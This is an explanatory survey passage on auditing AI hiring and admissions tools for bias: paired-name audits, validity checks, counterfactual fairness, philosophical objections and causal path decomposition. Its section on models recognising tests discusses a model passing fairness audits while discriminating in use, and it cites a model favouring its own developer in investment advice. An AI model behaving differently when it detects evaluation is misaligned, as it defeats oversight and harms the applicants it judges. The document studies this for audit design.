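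The difference could also come from the models, since developers may have reduced this bias between 2025 and 2026. The reasoning setting is a less likely explanation, because Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off wherever they could, and Karvonen and Marks found some of their largest gaps when models answered without reasoning. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, the gap in hiring ratings shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points. Reasoning may therefore reduce the bias, but the last row of the Gemini table shows that it doesn't reliably do so.

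The choice of applications is another possible explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran's models approved 56 percent of hiring applications, so the approval rate was not near a ceiling. But if the 600 answers for Black names and the 600 for White names had varied independently, the gap in approval rates would have had a standard error of about 2.9 points. The actual standard error was 0.17 points, which means that a model nearly always gave the same answer to a profile whatever the name. Names may have had no influence, or few of the 12 profiles may have been borderline, in which case a modest preference would rarely have changed a yes to a no. The small rating gap is some evidence for the second possibility.

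Running the 2026 models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés, with and without the company details, would distinguish between most of these explanations. Until someone does that, an employer whose prompts contain a full job description shouldn't rely on an audit that found no bias using plain prompts.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a fairness audit would pass the audit and discriminate in use. To find out how often models recognize audits, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request was for.

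When the models chose from five possible answers, they called every transparent bundle a fairness test. But they said the same of 74 percent of the placebo bundles, which contained no demographic comparison, so the list probably suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they identified 89 percent of transparent bundles as fairness or bias tests, 2 percent of disguised ones and none of the single applications. By this measure, disguising a bundle hides the test from the models, and so does the usual method of submitting each version of an application in a separate request.

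It is harder to tell whether recognition changes the decisions. Lukk suggests recognition may explain why models split money equally in transparent bundles, but offers two other explanations. The prompts may resemble bias tests from the models' training, or the models may be right to treat people equally when their appeals differ only in the name. Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and sex, because models rarely split money equally when the appeals differ in the cause of need.

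That comparison is weak evidence, since the cause gives a model a reason to distinguish between claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control. They gave the models four copies of an application that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and the models tied these every time, as they did copies that differed in race. But the models also described 89 percent of the hobby and neighborhood bundles as fairness tests, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from recognizing a test or from seeing otherwise identical applications.

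A pass on a transparent bundle is therefore very weak evidence. Even if the model doesn't recognize the test, the pass shows only that it treats identical files identically when they are side by side, and real hiring almost never presents them that way. A pass on single applications is better evidence, because the models showed no sign of recognizing those as tests. It still isn't conclusive, since a model's answer about the purpose of a request may not reflect what influenced its decision.

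Recognition also matters less for biases that developers haven't trained models to avoid. Using matched prompts, as in a paired audit, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the investment was in OpenAI. A good result on race and sex is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of favoritism.

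### Tools that look fair because they cannot judge

A screener that gives every applicant the same score will pass any paired audit. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, looked for this problem in eight free, publicly available AI platforms. On two of three test résumés, the fast version of Grok gave the same average score whatever the name. On the third, from an underqualified candidate, it scored named versions slightly lower than a version without a name.

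Webster then submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources manager job, Grok gave a human resources manager 92 points out of 100, a bank call center manager 92 and a finance manager 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. For a finance director job, Grok gave a service worker with no finance experience an average of 15 points. It gave 92 to a similar résumé stuffed with finance terms, including a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital.

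Three résumés are too few to judge a model's general ability, and the score of 15 shows that Grok made some distinctions. But an employer who had seen only the name test would not have known that a few keywords could be worth 77 points.

A larger test needs many pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from 186 real job descriptions. They wrote a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger version. A competent screener should choose the stronger candidate in these pairs and decline to choose between equally qualified candidates who differ only in demographic details.

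The researchers also repeated the test with anonymized real résumés for software engineers, which gave these results for five of their nine models:

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Declined although one was stronger | Declined when the two were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 21% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 57% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 13% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 10% | 100% |
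| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 8% | 82% |

Llama 3.3 looks fairer than GPT-5 on equal pairs alone, but the other columns show that Llama declined to choose in most cases, including those with a clearly better candidate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also treated equal candidates equally, but it usually distinguished between unequal ones, so its result is much better evidence of fairness.

A competent model can also be unfair. On the synthetic résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model, but it still selected some groups more often than others when it had to choose between equally qualified candidates. GPT-5 showed almost no such differences. Castleman and colleagues point out that their pairs are simpler than real decisions, where one candidate may have better experience and the other better training. A model that passes on these pairs may therefore still do badly on harder comparisons, though a model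 that fails on them isn't ready to screen applicants.

### Design checks for the next audit

Suppose the Texas school district from the first example wants to audit its résumé screener, using the 801 teaching applications. These studies support several checks:

- **Use the real task.** The prompts should contain the district's own job postings and instructions, with the answer format and reasoning setting that recruiters will use. If the district interviews one applicant in five, the screener should select one in five during the audit, to avoid a ceiling effect.
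- **Test each format in use.** If recruiters will see both individual ratings and a ranked list, the auditor should test both. In the rankings, each bundle should mix different applications, and the auditor should rotate the names and the order.
- **Compare the applications behind each group.** Before interpreting a gap, the auditor should confirm that every group's names appeared on the same applications equally often. This applies to every subset of the data too, since that is where Vohra and Ravikiran's false alarm arose.
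- **Plant a bias.** The auditor should tell a copy of the screener to mark down one group by the smallest amount the district would want to catch. If the audit misses it, a clean result for the real screener means little.
- **Set the margin first.** If 6 percent of pairs get different decisions, as in the earlier invented example, 801 pairs give a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If there is no true gap, the audit then has about an 80 percent chance of ruling out gaps of 2.5 points or more. A district that wants to rule out a 1-point gap needs about 5,000 pairs.
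- **Check competence in the same run.** The auditor can remove a required teaching certificate from some copies and see whether their ratings fall. If they don't, the district has no reason to use the screener, however evenly it treats the names.

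## Counterfactual fairness and whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Paired-case audits change what a file says about a person's group and leave the rest unchanged. But group membership may already have affected the rest. A test score, for example, may be lower because of the schools the applicant could attend. Counterfactual fairness accounts for these earlier effects by requiring that a person's prediction be the same as it would have been if the protected attribute had been different and everything it affects had changed accordingly.

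Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced the requirement in *Counterfactual Fairness*. To check it, an auditor needs a mathematical model of how the attribute affects everything else. Data can't fully determine that model. Several philosophers and legal scholars also argue that it is confused to ask how race or sex affects everything else.

### The definition and how to compute it

Kusner and colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. The model also includes background factors, written U, which nothing else in the model affects and which account for differences between individuals. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

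P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every possible value a′ of the attribute. Here A is the protected attribute, a is its actual value, and X stands for the other observed facts. The notation A←a′ means that the auditor sets the attribute to a′ and recalculates whatever depends on it. The conditions after the vertical bar are the same on both sides because both sides describe the same person. In words, given what the auditor knows about this person, every prediction must be as likely after the change as before it.

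Suppose that a test score equals ability, less 5 points for members of Group B. The equation is score = U − 5B, where U is ability and B is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A member scores 70, and the pass mark is 72. The auditor works out the counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors. If 70 = U − 5, then U is 75.
2. Change the attribute. The auditor sets B to 0 and keeps U at 75.
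3. Recalculate everything downstream. The new score is 75 − 0 = 75, which is a pass.

This person failed but would have passed as a non-member, so the pass rule is not counterfactually fair. An audit that changed only the group label would leave the score at 70 and find nothing. (In this example the score reveals U exactly. In a model with more unknowns, the auditor can infer only a range of likely values for U, which is why the definition compares probabilities.)

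Adding 5 points to members' scores would satisfy the requirement, because the decision would then depend only on ability. But the adjusted rule would fail an audit that changed only the label. The table shows both audits of the person who scored 70:

| Rule | Change only the label | Recalculate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at 72 | Fails either way | Fails as a member, passes otherwise |
| Add 5 points for members, then pass at 72 | Passes as a member, fails otherwise | Passes either way |

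The two audits therefore reach different conclusions about both rules. US employers couldn't simply adopt the adjusted rule, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits them from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

Kusner and colleagues similarly prove that leaving race out of a prediction can make it unfair. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by car color alone overcharges them. If the insurer includes race in a simple linear model, the model can subtract the part of the color preference that comes from race. The price is then fair because it depends only on aggressiveness.

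Like a demand for equal selection rates, counterfactual fairness can exclude a perfect predictor. If some people lose their jobs because of employers' prejudice and then default on loans, a bank that predicted every default correctly would violate the requirement. Kusner and colleagues accept this because the borrowers are not to blame for the prejudice, though they acknowledge that it may sound unfair to banks. The basic definition also does not distinguish between a test that mismeasures a skill and a society that kept someone from learning it, a difference that would matter a great deal to patients if the test were a surgeons' exam. Kusner and colleagues suggest a variant that treats some causal paths as acceptable, which requires separating the parts of an effect that travel along different paths.

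The researchers tried the method on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The safest approach would have been to use only inputs that race and sex don't affect, but they believed both inputs were affected, so they made stronger assumptions. One version inferred a hidden factor called knowledge, assumed to be independent of race and sex. Another subtracted from each score the part that race and sex predicted, much like restoring the 5 points. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all inputs, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with the knowledge factor and 0.918 with the subtraction. The loss of accuracy is modest, and some loss was to be expected because the researchers considered the first-year grades biased too.

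The fairness results are harder to interpret because they apply to real students only if the model used to produce them is right. To test whether ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their own knowledge model was true and generated counterfactual students from it. Changing a student's race changed the predictions, but changing sex had little effect because the model contained only a weak link from sex to the scores.

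### Models that fit the same data and disagree

The calculation for the person who scored 70 depends on assumptions that a 5-point gap between group averages can't confirm. If worse schooling also lowered members' ability by 3 points, this person would have scored 78 as a non-member. If the region where people grew up both made them more likely to belong to Group B and lowered their scores by 5 points, changing membership alone would leave the score at 70.

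The example also assumes that every member loses the same number of points. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, relies on a similar assumption and defends it partly on moral grounds. Past research often mistook the effects of social conditions for innate differences, so Rehill considers it safest to treat group differences as errors in measurement or modeling. This is a reasonable default for a system designer, but it isn't evidence that each member lost the same amount. As Rehill points out, nobody can check this directly because the counterfactual outcome is never observed.

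Suppose that half of Group B scores 60 and half scores 70, while half of everyone else scores 65 and half scores 75. Background factors are the same in both groups. In a uniform model, membership in Group B lowers every member's score by 5 points. In an uneven model, the test includes passages on topics unfamiliar to some members, who lose 15 points, and familiar to others, who gain 5.

| Actual score of a Group B member | Score as a non-member, uniform model | Score as a non-member, uneven model |
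|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65, still fails | 75, would pass |
| 70 | 75, would pass | 65, still fails |

Both models reproduce the scores in each group exactly, and in both the average loss is 5 points. In both, half of Group B would have passed, but it is a different half in each. Even an experiment that somehow assigned people to groups at random could not show which model is right, because it would reveal each person's score in only one group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable.

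An auditor could avoid the problem by measuring only the average effect of group membership, which an experiment could reveal. Kusner and colleagues reject this as a standard of fairness because the average effect can be zero even when a system discriminates strongly against half of the people and equally strongly in favor of the other half.

Another response is to calculate bounds, which are the highest and lowest answers that any model consistent with the data allows. Suppose that 60 percent of other test-takers pass but only 40 percent of Group B do, and that the groups again have the same background factors. Without the effect of membership, 60 percent of Group B would have passed, so at least 20 percent of the group must have failed because of membership. The figure could be as high as 60 percent if membership hurt everyone who failed and helped everyone who passed. If the auditor can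 also assume that membership never helps anyone, the figure is exactly 20 percent, or one in three of those who failed. That may justify changing the test, but it doesn't identify the people who deserve a different result.

An auditor can also use several models at once. In a follow-up paper, Kusner and colleagues developed a way to make a prediction approximately fair under competing models. The table shows why exact fairness is impractical. To be exactly fair under the uniform model, a rule must treat a member who scores 60 like a non-member who scores 65, and a member who scores 70 like a non-member who scores 75. Under the uneven model, it must pair 60 with 75 and 70 with 65. A rule that satisfies both has to give everyone the same decision, which makes the test useless. Allowing small differences avoids this, but the more the models differ, the less use the rule can make of the score.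 An auditor who only needs to report on an existing rule has an easier task and can give the result under each model, noting that the results differ for the person who scored 70.

### The argument that race cannot change while the person stays the same

Courts also use counterfactual language. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a decision that Pearl cites in support of his theory of discrimination. The central question there is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces the same causal idea through audit studies, fairness criteria for algorithms and US law. If the idea is wrong, the error affects much more than the work of Kusner and colleagues.

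Kohler-Hausmann (2019), a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, argues that it is wrong in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian goes around New York made up as a white man. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say that race caused a decision is to compare what would happen to the same person under two races.
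2. The comparison must change race at the time of the decision without rewriting the person's past.
3. Race shapes a person's whole life, from prenatal care to neighborhood and schooling.
4. A change of race that left all of this in place would therefore change only outward signs, such as skin color or a name.
5. Race is more than its outward signs. It is a social category, and the signs matter only because of the meanings and inequalities that history has attached to them.

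It follows that there is no such thing as an effect of race alone on an otherwise identical person, and that discrimination can't be defined as one.

Some statisticians had already objected to calling race a cause, because nobody can assign it in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that something can be a cause even if it is impossible to manipulate in practice. Her objection concerns what an imagined change of race would mean. The ban on rewriting the past also rules out some questions that have nothing to do with race. For example, nobody can say how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected ridership on the Washington subway without also deciding which earlier events, such as voter turnout, would have been different.

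The rule against changing the past applies more naturally to a label swap than to counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues recalculate everything that the attribute has affected, including a person's past. For them, "the same person" means someone with the same background factors. But those factors are hard to find if the attribute affects a person's whole life. If schooling helped to form ability, ability is no longer a background factor, and the auditor has to look for an earlier one. Talent at birth doesn't qualify either if prenatal care differs by race. The calculation remains possible in principle, but its main input becomes something that nobody has measured and perhaps nobody could.

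#### Causes and parts

Some argue that sex, like race, is more than its signs. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. A causal analyst would draw one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission, then study one while holding the other fixed. This assumes modularity, which means that changing one causal link leaves the others unchanged.

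Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails here because some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare sex to Catholicism. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes the religion what it is, rather than an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a temple instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, they argue, the association of math with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society.

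They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes make no difference to how people live. On this view, the remaining direct effect is wrong because of the social patterns that an analyst holds fixed.

The earlobe example is good evidence that the wrongness of discrimination depends on social facts. It doesn't establish that counterfactuals about sex are meaningless, since a claim can be true without explaining why it matters. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to imagine a single Catholic who skips Mass, but their point concerns the category as a whole. An auditor who changes the sex on one application doesn't change the category, including its association of math with men. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about a different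 society, such as how Berkeley would have treated women if equal numbers of women and men had applied to study math.

#### Which alternative world to compare

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* by comparing theories of race. Some people deny that races exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Others regard race as a product of history and power, in which case an analyst can't separate it from its social setting. Only the view that race is a biological trait seems to fit a model in which an analyst can simply change its value, and that view is scientifically outdated.

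They also point out that such counterfactuals are vague. Suppose a law school rejects an applicant named Nora, who is Latina. To judge whether it would have admitted her if she had not been Latina, someone has to choose which version of Nora to consider. One has the same grades and school, while another grew up in a different family and town. The school might reject the first and admit the second. The test example has the same ambiguity, since changing the label gives a score of 70 and recalculating gives 75.

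Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, which isn't quite what Kusner and colleagues propose. But they also ask how anyone knows which features don't depend on race, and the definition provides no way to tell. They want developers to state which theory of race they are using, which features they hold fixed and why, but they don't recommend abandoning counterfactuals altogether. An auditor could reasonably demand the same information in a report.

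### Changing a perception, a signal or a consequence

Defenders of causal methods have tried to find something more specific to change than race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* identifies two main proposals. One is to change the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, for example by swapping the person's name. The other is to treat race as a cluster of components and change one of them, such as the schooling a person receives over a lifetime.

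The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying perceived race. The change then occurs in the employer's perception, when the employer learns the applicant's race, so nobody has to imagine the applicant with a different past. This describes a name swap well if the employer or AI model infers race from the name. The models in the audit by Keita and colleagues rarely did so for White applicants.

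In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply that perceiving someone's race changes how people interpret the other facts in a file. They cite research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. They also imagine a prosecutor comparing the files of a Black person and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the white person's presence there surprising and the Black person's unremarkable, so the same location can mean different things in the two files.

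This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to separate the effect of race from the effect of everything that race suggests, but less of a problem for someone auditing a résumé screener. If a language model gives less credit for the same degree when the name changes, the audit records the change in output. The auditor can't tell whether the model penalized the name itself or gave the degree less weight because of it, but the employer has reason to worry in either case.

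An auditor who focuses on the signal doesn't even have to establish what the decision-maker perceived. The auditor changes the name and reports what the tool did. This is the safest way to describe a name swap on an AI system, because the auditor controls every word of the input and can rerun the same file. But the result covers only applicants whose names send that signal.

Neither approach captures the effect of a lifetime of different schooling. When a machine scores the test, nobody perceives the person's race, so perceived race has no effect and the score stays at 70. Kohler-Hausmann notes that this approach excludes the effects race had on people before they met the decision-maker. That may be the right boundary for deciding what to blame an employer for, but it leaves out the missing 5 points. Changing a signal doesn't recover them either. Replacing the name of the applicant's school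 with the name of a more prestigious one would show how the screener responds to the name, but not what the applicant would have learned at that school.

Kohler-Hausmann discusses a proposal by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", such as name, neighborhood and dialect, and to study one stick at a time. This adds nothing to a name swap, which already changes a single stick. It works better for schooling, because researchers can study schools without imagining anyone with a different race. Suppose a city used a lottery to assign places at a better-funded school, and the winners later scored 5 points higher on average. An auditor could then say that unequal schooling lowers students' scores by about 5 points on average. The auditor still couldn't say that the person who scored 70 would have scored 75 with better schooling, because some students may have gained 15 points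 and others lost 5.

Kusner and colleagues defend their own use of race in a similar way. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each possible individually even if nobody could make them all together. The effects of these changes are hard to add up. A lottery can reveal the effect of one school, but no study has changed a person's school, neighborhood, medical care and treatment by strangers all at once. Kohler-Hausmann also objects that the effect of one change may differ once others are made. This is a minor concern for a few hundred lottery places, since the city stays much as it was, but a major one for estimating what would happen if Black and white families lived in equally prosperous neighborhoods everywhere.

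### Which audit claims survive

Suppose that the objection is correct and race and sex can't be treated as separate causes. Auditors would lose some of their claims but keep many of the most useful ones:

| Claim | If the objection holds |
|---|---|
| Changing the name changed the screener's answer in 6 percent of files. | Stands |
| Group B passes less often than everyone else. | Stands |
| Better-funded schools raise scores by an average of 5 points. | Stands if the study of schools is sound |
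| The screener discriminates by race. | Stands only with a stated view of who should be treated alike |
| Race alone caused this rejection. | Falls |
| This applicant would have passed if she had been of another race. | Falls |

Kohler-Hausmann doesn't reject audit studies, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the conclusions of much of this work, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiments. They think these studies are convincing because nearly everyone agrees that employers should treat people with those résumés alike. When people disagree about that, the same method is less conclusive. In one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs in identical skirts, and employers make fewer offers to the man. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks employers should be allowed to expect people to wear.

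Treating a finding of no difference as evidence of fairness also requires a moral premise. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study in which Gaebler, Goel and others found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when the charges and arrest records were alike. The researchers concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging. But if police arrest Black people more readily, the same number of past arrests may indicate less wrongdoing by a Black person than by a white person. Someone who thinks prosecutors should account for this difference in policing would expect them to charge Black people less often, and would not see equal rates as evidence of fairness.

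The same reasoning applies to the recent hiring audits in which models slightly favored Black names. Whether that is unfair to White applicants depends partly on whether identical résumés are evidence of equal ability when one applicant faced more obstacles. This argument wouldn't protect an employer in court, however, because Title VII covers applicants of every race.

The objection weakens counterfactual fairness the most. If it is correct, the claim that a system is counterfactually fair can't be a fact about what would have happened to real people had their race been different. The claim can still be about a model, for example by meaning that the decision doesn't depend on the 5-point deduction in the equation.

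An employer could test the complaint about the test itself without a counterfactual about race, by checking whether Group B members who score 70 do the job as well as other people who score 75. If they do, the test underrates them by 5 points, whatever the reason. But if the pass mark is 72, the employer would have to hire some people who scored below it to find out.

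## Splitting a group difference into causal paths

When a system selects one group less often than another, an auditor can divide the gap into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the decision. The indirect effect runs through mediators, which are variables that the attribute affects and that affect the decision. The rest comes from confounders, which affect both the attribute and the decision. This analysis treats race or sex as a cause, so anyone who rejects that can read its results only as statements about a model.

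### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a university uses an AI system to choose among applicants to two departments. The system admits 60 percent of applicants to the first department and 20 percent to the second, with the same rates for men and women. Of the men, 80 percent apply to the first department. Of the women, 30 percent do. The overall admission rates are:

- Men: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.52
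- Women: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32

The gap is 20 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.62.

Let 1 stand for men, 0 for women and W for the department. Y(1, W(0)) is the decision if the system treats the applicant as a man but the applicant chooses a department as a woman would. The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are:

NDE = P(Y(1, W(0)) = admitted) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = admitted)

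NIE = P(Y(0, W(1)) = admitted) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = admitted)

The direct effect is how much the admission rate would change if the system treated everyone as a man instead of as a woman, while everyone still applied where women apply. The indirect effect is how much the rate would change if everyone applied where men apply instead of where women apply, while the system still treated everyone as a woman.

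Nobody is a man in one respect and a woman in the other, so no records contain these mixed cases. If there are no confounders, however, the auditor can calculate both effects from ordinary admission rates. The sums run over the departments, w:

NDE = Σ [P(admitted | man, w) − P(admitted | woman, w)] × P(w | woman)

NIE = Σ P(admitted | woman, w) × [P(w | man) − P(w | woman)]

The first formula gives (0.60 − 0.60) × 0.30 + (0.20 − 0.20) × 0.70 = 0. The second gives 0.60 × 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.20. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the whole gap comes through the choice of department.

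The two effects don't always add up to the gap. Suppose the first department admitted 70 percent of men and still 60 percent of women. The gap would be 28 points, but the formulas give a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of 20. The missing 5 points arise because the men's advantage is in the department where more men apply. The auditor can make the effects add up to 28 by calculating the direct effect with men's choices of department instead of women's (8 + 20), or by keeping women's choices and calculating the indirect effect with men's admission rates (3 + 25). *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) recommends averaging the two versions of each effect, which here gives 5.5 points direct and 22.5 indirect.

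### Simpson's paradox

In the original example, women do worse than men overall but equally well in each department. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups. The pattern would reverse if the system admitted women at 65 percent in the first department and 25 percent in the second, 5 points above the men's rate in each. Women's overall rate would then be 37 percent, still 15 points below the men's.

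Both comparisons are correct. A woman has a better chance than a man in either department, but most women apply to the one that rejects most applicants. The overall rate is a weighted average of the department rates, and the weights differ between men and women. The Berkeley admissions data show the same pattern.

The finer comparison is not always the right one. If the system itself had assigned applicants to departments, comparing applicants within departments would hide the decision that put women at a disadvantage.

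### The part due to confounders

In their standard fairness model, Plečko and Bareinboim sort all variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. The auditor must decide which group each variable belongs to. Birthplace, for example, is a confounder in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). The auditor doesn't have to work out the causal links among the confounders or among the mediators.

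The part of a gap that comes from confounders is the spurious effect. With Y(1) for the decision if the applicant were a man, it is:

spurious effect = P(Y(1) = admitted | man) − P(Y(1) = admitted | woman)

The auditor imagines that everyone is a man and has the mediators they would have had as a man. If the actual men still do better than the actual women, their sex can't be the reason.

*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua) uses artificial hiring data to illustrate the effect of a confounder. In this data set, employers hire 28.9 percent of liberals and 37.3 percent of conservatives. Political belief affects how much community service people do and where they live. Socioeconomic status is the confounder, because low status makes people both more likely to be liberal and less likely to be hired.

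| Part of the difference | Effect of being liberal, in points |
|---|---|
| Direct | −11.7 |
| Through community service | +13.5 |
| Through place of residence | +2.7 |
| Total effect of political belief | +2.7 |
| Remainder, due to socioeconomic status | −11.1 |
| Observed gap | −8.4 |

The first three figures add up to 4.5 instead of 2.7 because the effects interact, as in the 28-point example. Being liberal slightly helps an applicant overall, although liberals are hired less often and employers penalize them directly. An auditor who saw only the 8.4-point gap would get the direction of the total effect wrong.

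### A real pay gap

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their framework to 2018 US Census data on government employees. Men earned about $14,000 a year more than women on average. The confounders were age, race and nationality, and the mediators were family status, education and work-related information.

| Part | Estimate | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
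| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

These add up to $13,431, which is close to the observed gap. On this reading, differences in age, race and nationality made the gap slightly smaller. (The published formula subtracts the spurious part, which would give $16,781, so the figure probably follows the opposite sign convention.)

Plečko and Bareinboim treat the direct effect as evidence that the employer treated women differently. That is plausible, but "direct" only means that the effect doesn't run through any of the listed mediators. In the admissions example, an auditor with no record of the departments would report all 20 points as a direct effect. Similarly, the $9,980 includes the effect of anything about the employees' jobs that the data left out.

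### Effects that cancel out

A direct effect of zero can hide discrimination in both directions because it is an average. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company has equal numbers of young and older applicants. It favors young men over young women, and older women over older men, by the same 20 points. When the overall result shows no direct effect, Plečko and Bareinboim recommend repeating the test within groups defined by the confounders, such as age.

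Effects along different paths can also cancel out. Suppose women do their jobs better than men and so earn one unit more, but a biased manager adds one unit to every man's salary. Sex then has no total effect on pay, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness, yet women earn less than men who perform equally well.

This matters for audits of systems that developers have already adjusted to remove a gap. Plečko and Bareinboim tested three standard methods for removing gaps on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. All three greatly reduced the racial gap in predictions, but direct, indirect and spurious effects remained. They also proved that, in linear models with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate predictor with no gap almost never has all three effects at zero. A developer's claim to have eliminated a gap is therefore not evidence that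 the system ignores race.

### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (using an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages one group). Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment to the direct effect and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious effects. In their procedure, the auditor first tests whether the direct effect is zero. The auditor then tests the indirect and spurious effects, except where business necessity justifies the variables involved. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) states that every path outside the "business necessity set" must therefore have an effect of zero.

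The match with the law is only approximate. Disparate treatment usually involves intent, which a pay gap in census data can't establish. An employer who rejects people from certain postcodes to avoid hiring Black applicants is treating them differently on purpose, even though the effect runs through a mediator. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) argue in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that an indirect effect isn't necessarily unlawful, because employers may use a characteristic that depends on sex or race if it is relevant to the job.

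Responsibility can also depend on whether a tool added to a disparity or copied it. Binkyte and colleagues propose comparing the total effect of the protected attribute on past human decisions with its total effect on the tool's output. In their artificial data, being liberal raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 2.65 points when humans decided, but lowered it by 8.4 points when a tool relied mainly on place of residence. The tool never received anyone's political beliefs. Because the human decisions had favored liberals, an employer using the tool couldn't blame those decisions for the penalty.

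### Whether choice of department is an acceptable path

The admissions figures show that the 20-point gap runs through choice of department. Given the same data and causal graph, an auditor who considers that path acceptable will report no discrimination, while one who considers it unacceptable will report 20 points of discrimination.

The argument for accepting it is that applicants choose their departments. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to think it fair to use a voluntary characteristic. They also note that Berkeley's overall process was judged legal. A department with few places also has to reject most of its applicants, whoever they are.

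However, the choice of department may not be entirely free. In Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the Berkeley example, social pressures make women less likely to apply to science departments. The university also influences admission rates. If it gave the second department few places because mostly women applied there, the direct effect would still be zero, but few people would call the result fair.

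An auditor could investigate some of this, for example by looking for evidence that advisers steered women away from the first department, or by finding out how the university allocated places. But someone still has to decide whether a university should answer for pressures that began at school, which can't be settled with admissions data.

Two definitions make the judgment explicit by requiring the auditor to label the mediators. The auditor labels a mediator "resolving" if its dependence on the protected attribute is acceptable. A system has unresolved discrimination if any causal path from the attribute to the decision contains no resolving variable, so a direct path always counts. A system has proxy discrimination if a path passes through a variable that the auditor has labeled an unacceptable proxy. A path with no labeled variables therefore counts as discrimination only under the first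 definition.

Binkyte and colleagues use similar labels in the hiring example. They consider community service an acceptable explanation for a gap because it may be relevant to the job, and home address an unacceptable proxy. They accept a path with several mediators if at least one of them is acceptable, which is a generous rule. Suppose political belief affects where people live, and some neighborhoods offer fewer opportunities for community service. The path then runs through both address and community service, so the rule accepts it, but a test for proxy discrimination would flag it.

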